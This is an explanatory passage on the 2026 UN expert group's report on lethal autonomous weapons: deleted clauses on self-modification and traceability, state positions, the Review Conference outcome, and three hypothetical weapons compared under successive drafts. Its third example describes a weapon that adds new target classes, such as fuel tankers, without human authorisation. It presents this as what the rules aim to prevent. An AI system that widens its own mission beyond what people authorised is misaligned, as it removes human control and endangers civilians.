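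The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported soon afterwards that the text was not yet public. The UN disarmament office, UNODA (2026), has since listed it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. No readable copy of the adopted wording could be found, so what happened to the mission-parameters clause, by then paragraph 36D, has to be inferred from recorded statements.

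These statements suggest that the clause did not survive. Türkiye was still referring to paragraph 36D a few hours before adoption. The following week, France listed limits on a system's modification of its mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements. The United States said the group had not had enough time to agree on when and how to review modifications. Austria complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by a few delegations. France's remarks were transcribed by speech recognition, and probably interpreted too, so they are not conclusive. Anyone relying on paragraph 36D would need to check the report itself.

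Human Rights Watch says the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text. On 3 September, the chair had acknowledged that some delegations did not consider these to be agreed terms of humanitarian law with a shared meaning. Their objection has some merit, since even specialists use "predictable" in both a narrow and a broad sense. But the chair had added an explanation of the terms to address this objection, and the group apparently removed the terms anyway.

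Humanitarian law still applies to unpredictable weapons, so this deletion does not make them lawful. The chair also said the adopted measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A force might meet this requirement by testing software it cannot explain, but a duty of traceability would probably have required it to keep records showing why the weapon attacked a particular vehicle.

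The report settles, at least provisionally, which weapons the talks cover. According to the chair's explanation before adoption, this depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A Harop would therefore count even if an operator approved every attack, because it can also attack on its own. A remotely piloted drone would count once an update gave it that ability.

The chair also distinguished a particular group of targets that people have identified, such as one formation, from a class in which the weapon chooses its own targets. A weapon sent to find army trucks in a district clearly counts. The CBU-105 bomb might not, because a person picks the group of vehicles it attacks.

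### The Review Conference

The expert group's report is not binding. It recommended that the convention's Review Conference in November endorse the agreed elements and decide on further work. By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Those 70 were a majority of the 128 parties, but the decision required consensus.

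At the preparatory meeting in September, Austria and South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Switzerland said it still wanted a legally binding instrument. India preferred to continue deliberating. The United States asked for talks lasting several years, with more sessions and with subgroups on specific legal or technical issues. It also wanted states to voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Such exchanges could help outside reviewers, since states usually keep their legal reviews secret.

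According to the ICRC, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in October in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. The convention has 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. Despite this wide support, the vote cannot override a party that blocks consensus in Geneva.

A News reports that the Review Conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

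A reviewer who approves a weapon in 2027 will therefore have to apply existing law, but the weapon may still be in service when new international rules are adopted. It would be prudent to keep the records needed to check the weapon against the stricter drafts, such as who authorised each change and what evidence showed that its effects were foreseeable.

### Three weapons under the drafts

Suppose a force has three weapons that select their own targets. The first is a munition that hunts radars with frozen software. The second attacks military vehicles and uses a recogniser that people retrain every week. The third can add new target classes by itself during use.

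| | Frozen munition | Retrained weekly by people | Learns new target classes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2022 paper | Not prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited if people can stop it |
| ICRC's proposals | Allowed within strict limits | Allowed within strict limits if each version is predictable | Almost certainly prohibited |
| December 2025 draft | Allowed if people can anticipate and limit its effects | The same, with a review of significant modifications | States should prevent it |
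| September 2026 report, as participants describe it | Allowed if its use complies with humanitarian law | The same, apparently with no specific review of modifications | Apparently no specific limit, but humanitarian law applies |

#### The frozen munition

The frozen munition is the easiest to justify because nothing in it changes after approval and its targets, radars, are military by nature. However, China's acceptable class requires that people can suspend a weapon at any time, while the December draft would accept a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or deactivate itself. A munition that nobody can recall could therefore satisfy the draft but fall outside China's acceptable class.

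Freezing the software does not guarantee approval. If the force sends the munition over a town for nine hours, the commander may be unable to anticipate who will be near the radar it finds. The December draft would prohibit that use, even though the same munition might be acceptable over open sea.

#### The weapon retrained every week

The second weapon does not evolve in China's sense, since people retrain it. It also satisfies the clause on mission parameters, as long as a person really decides on each new version. Even the hasty approval of an overnight retraining described earlier would let the force say that a human had authorised the change. Neither the December clause nor the exception that Israel quoted specified how well informed that person must be.

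Under the December draft, someone would have to review each weekly version that significantly affected target identification or the weapon's anticipated effects. France and the United States described this protection as unfinished. Its absence may matter more in the next few years than the loss of the limit on self-modification, because armed forces already install retrained versions, whereas learning during a mission is still unconfirmed. The legal duties under Article 36 and national policies such as Directive 3000.09 still apply to the states they cover.

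#### The weapon that learns new targets

Suppose the third weapon starts with tanks as its targets and, after some weeks, adds fuel tankers because it often detects them travelling with tanks. This change would be significant by almost any measure. The December draft lists types of target among the things states should limit, so adding a type without human intervention is probably the clearest example of what the clause on mission parameters was meant to prevent. Fuel tankers are also often civilian vehicles, so targeting them fits poorly with the ICRC's restriction to objects that are military by nature.

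Türkiye's reading might allow the addition if the commander had authorised "military vehicles" instead of "tanks". The weapon could then treat some tankers as military vehicles without leaving its authorised parameters. To prevent this, the authorisation should name each target class and exclude any class that the weapon has not been tested on.

If the adopted report contains no limit on self-modification, the weapon's defenders could say that it breaks no specific agreed rule. The commander would still have to judge before each attack whether its effects would be lawful, and could not do so properly without knowing which classes the weapon has added since its last test.
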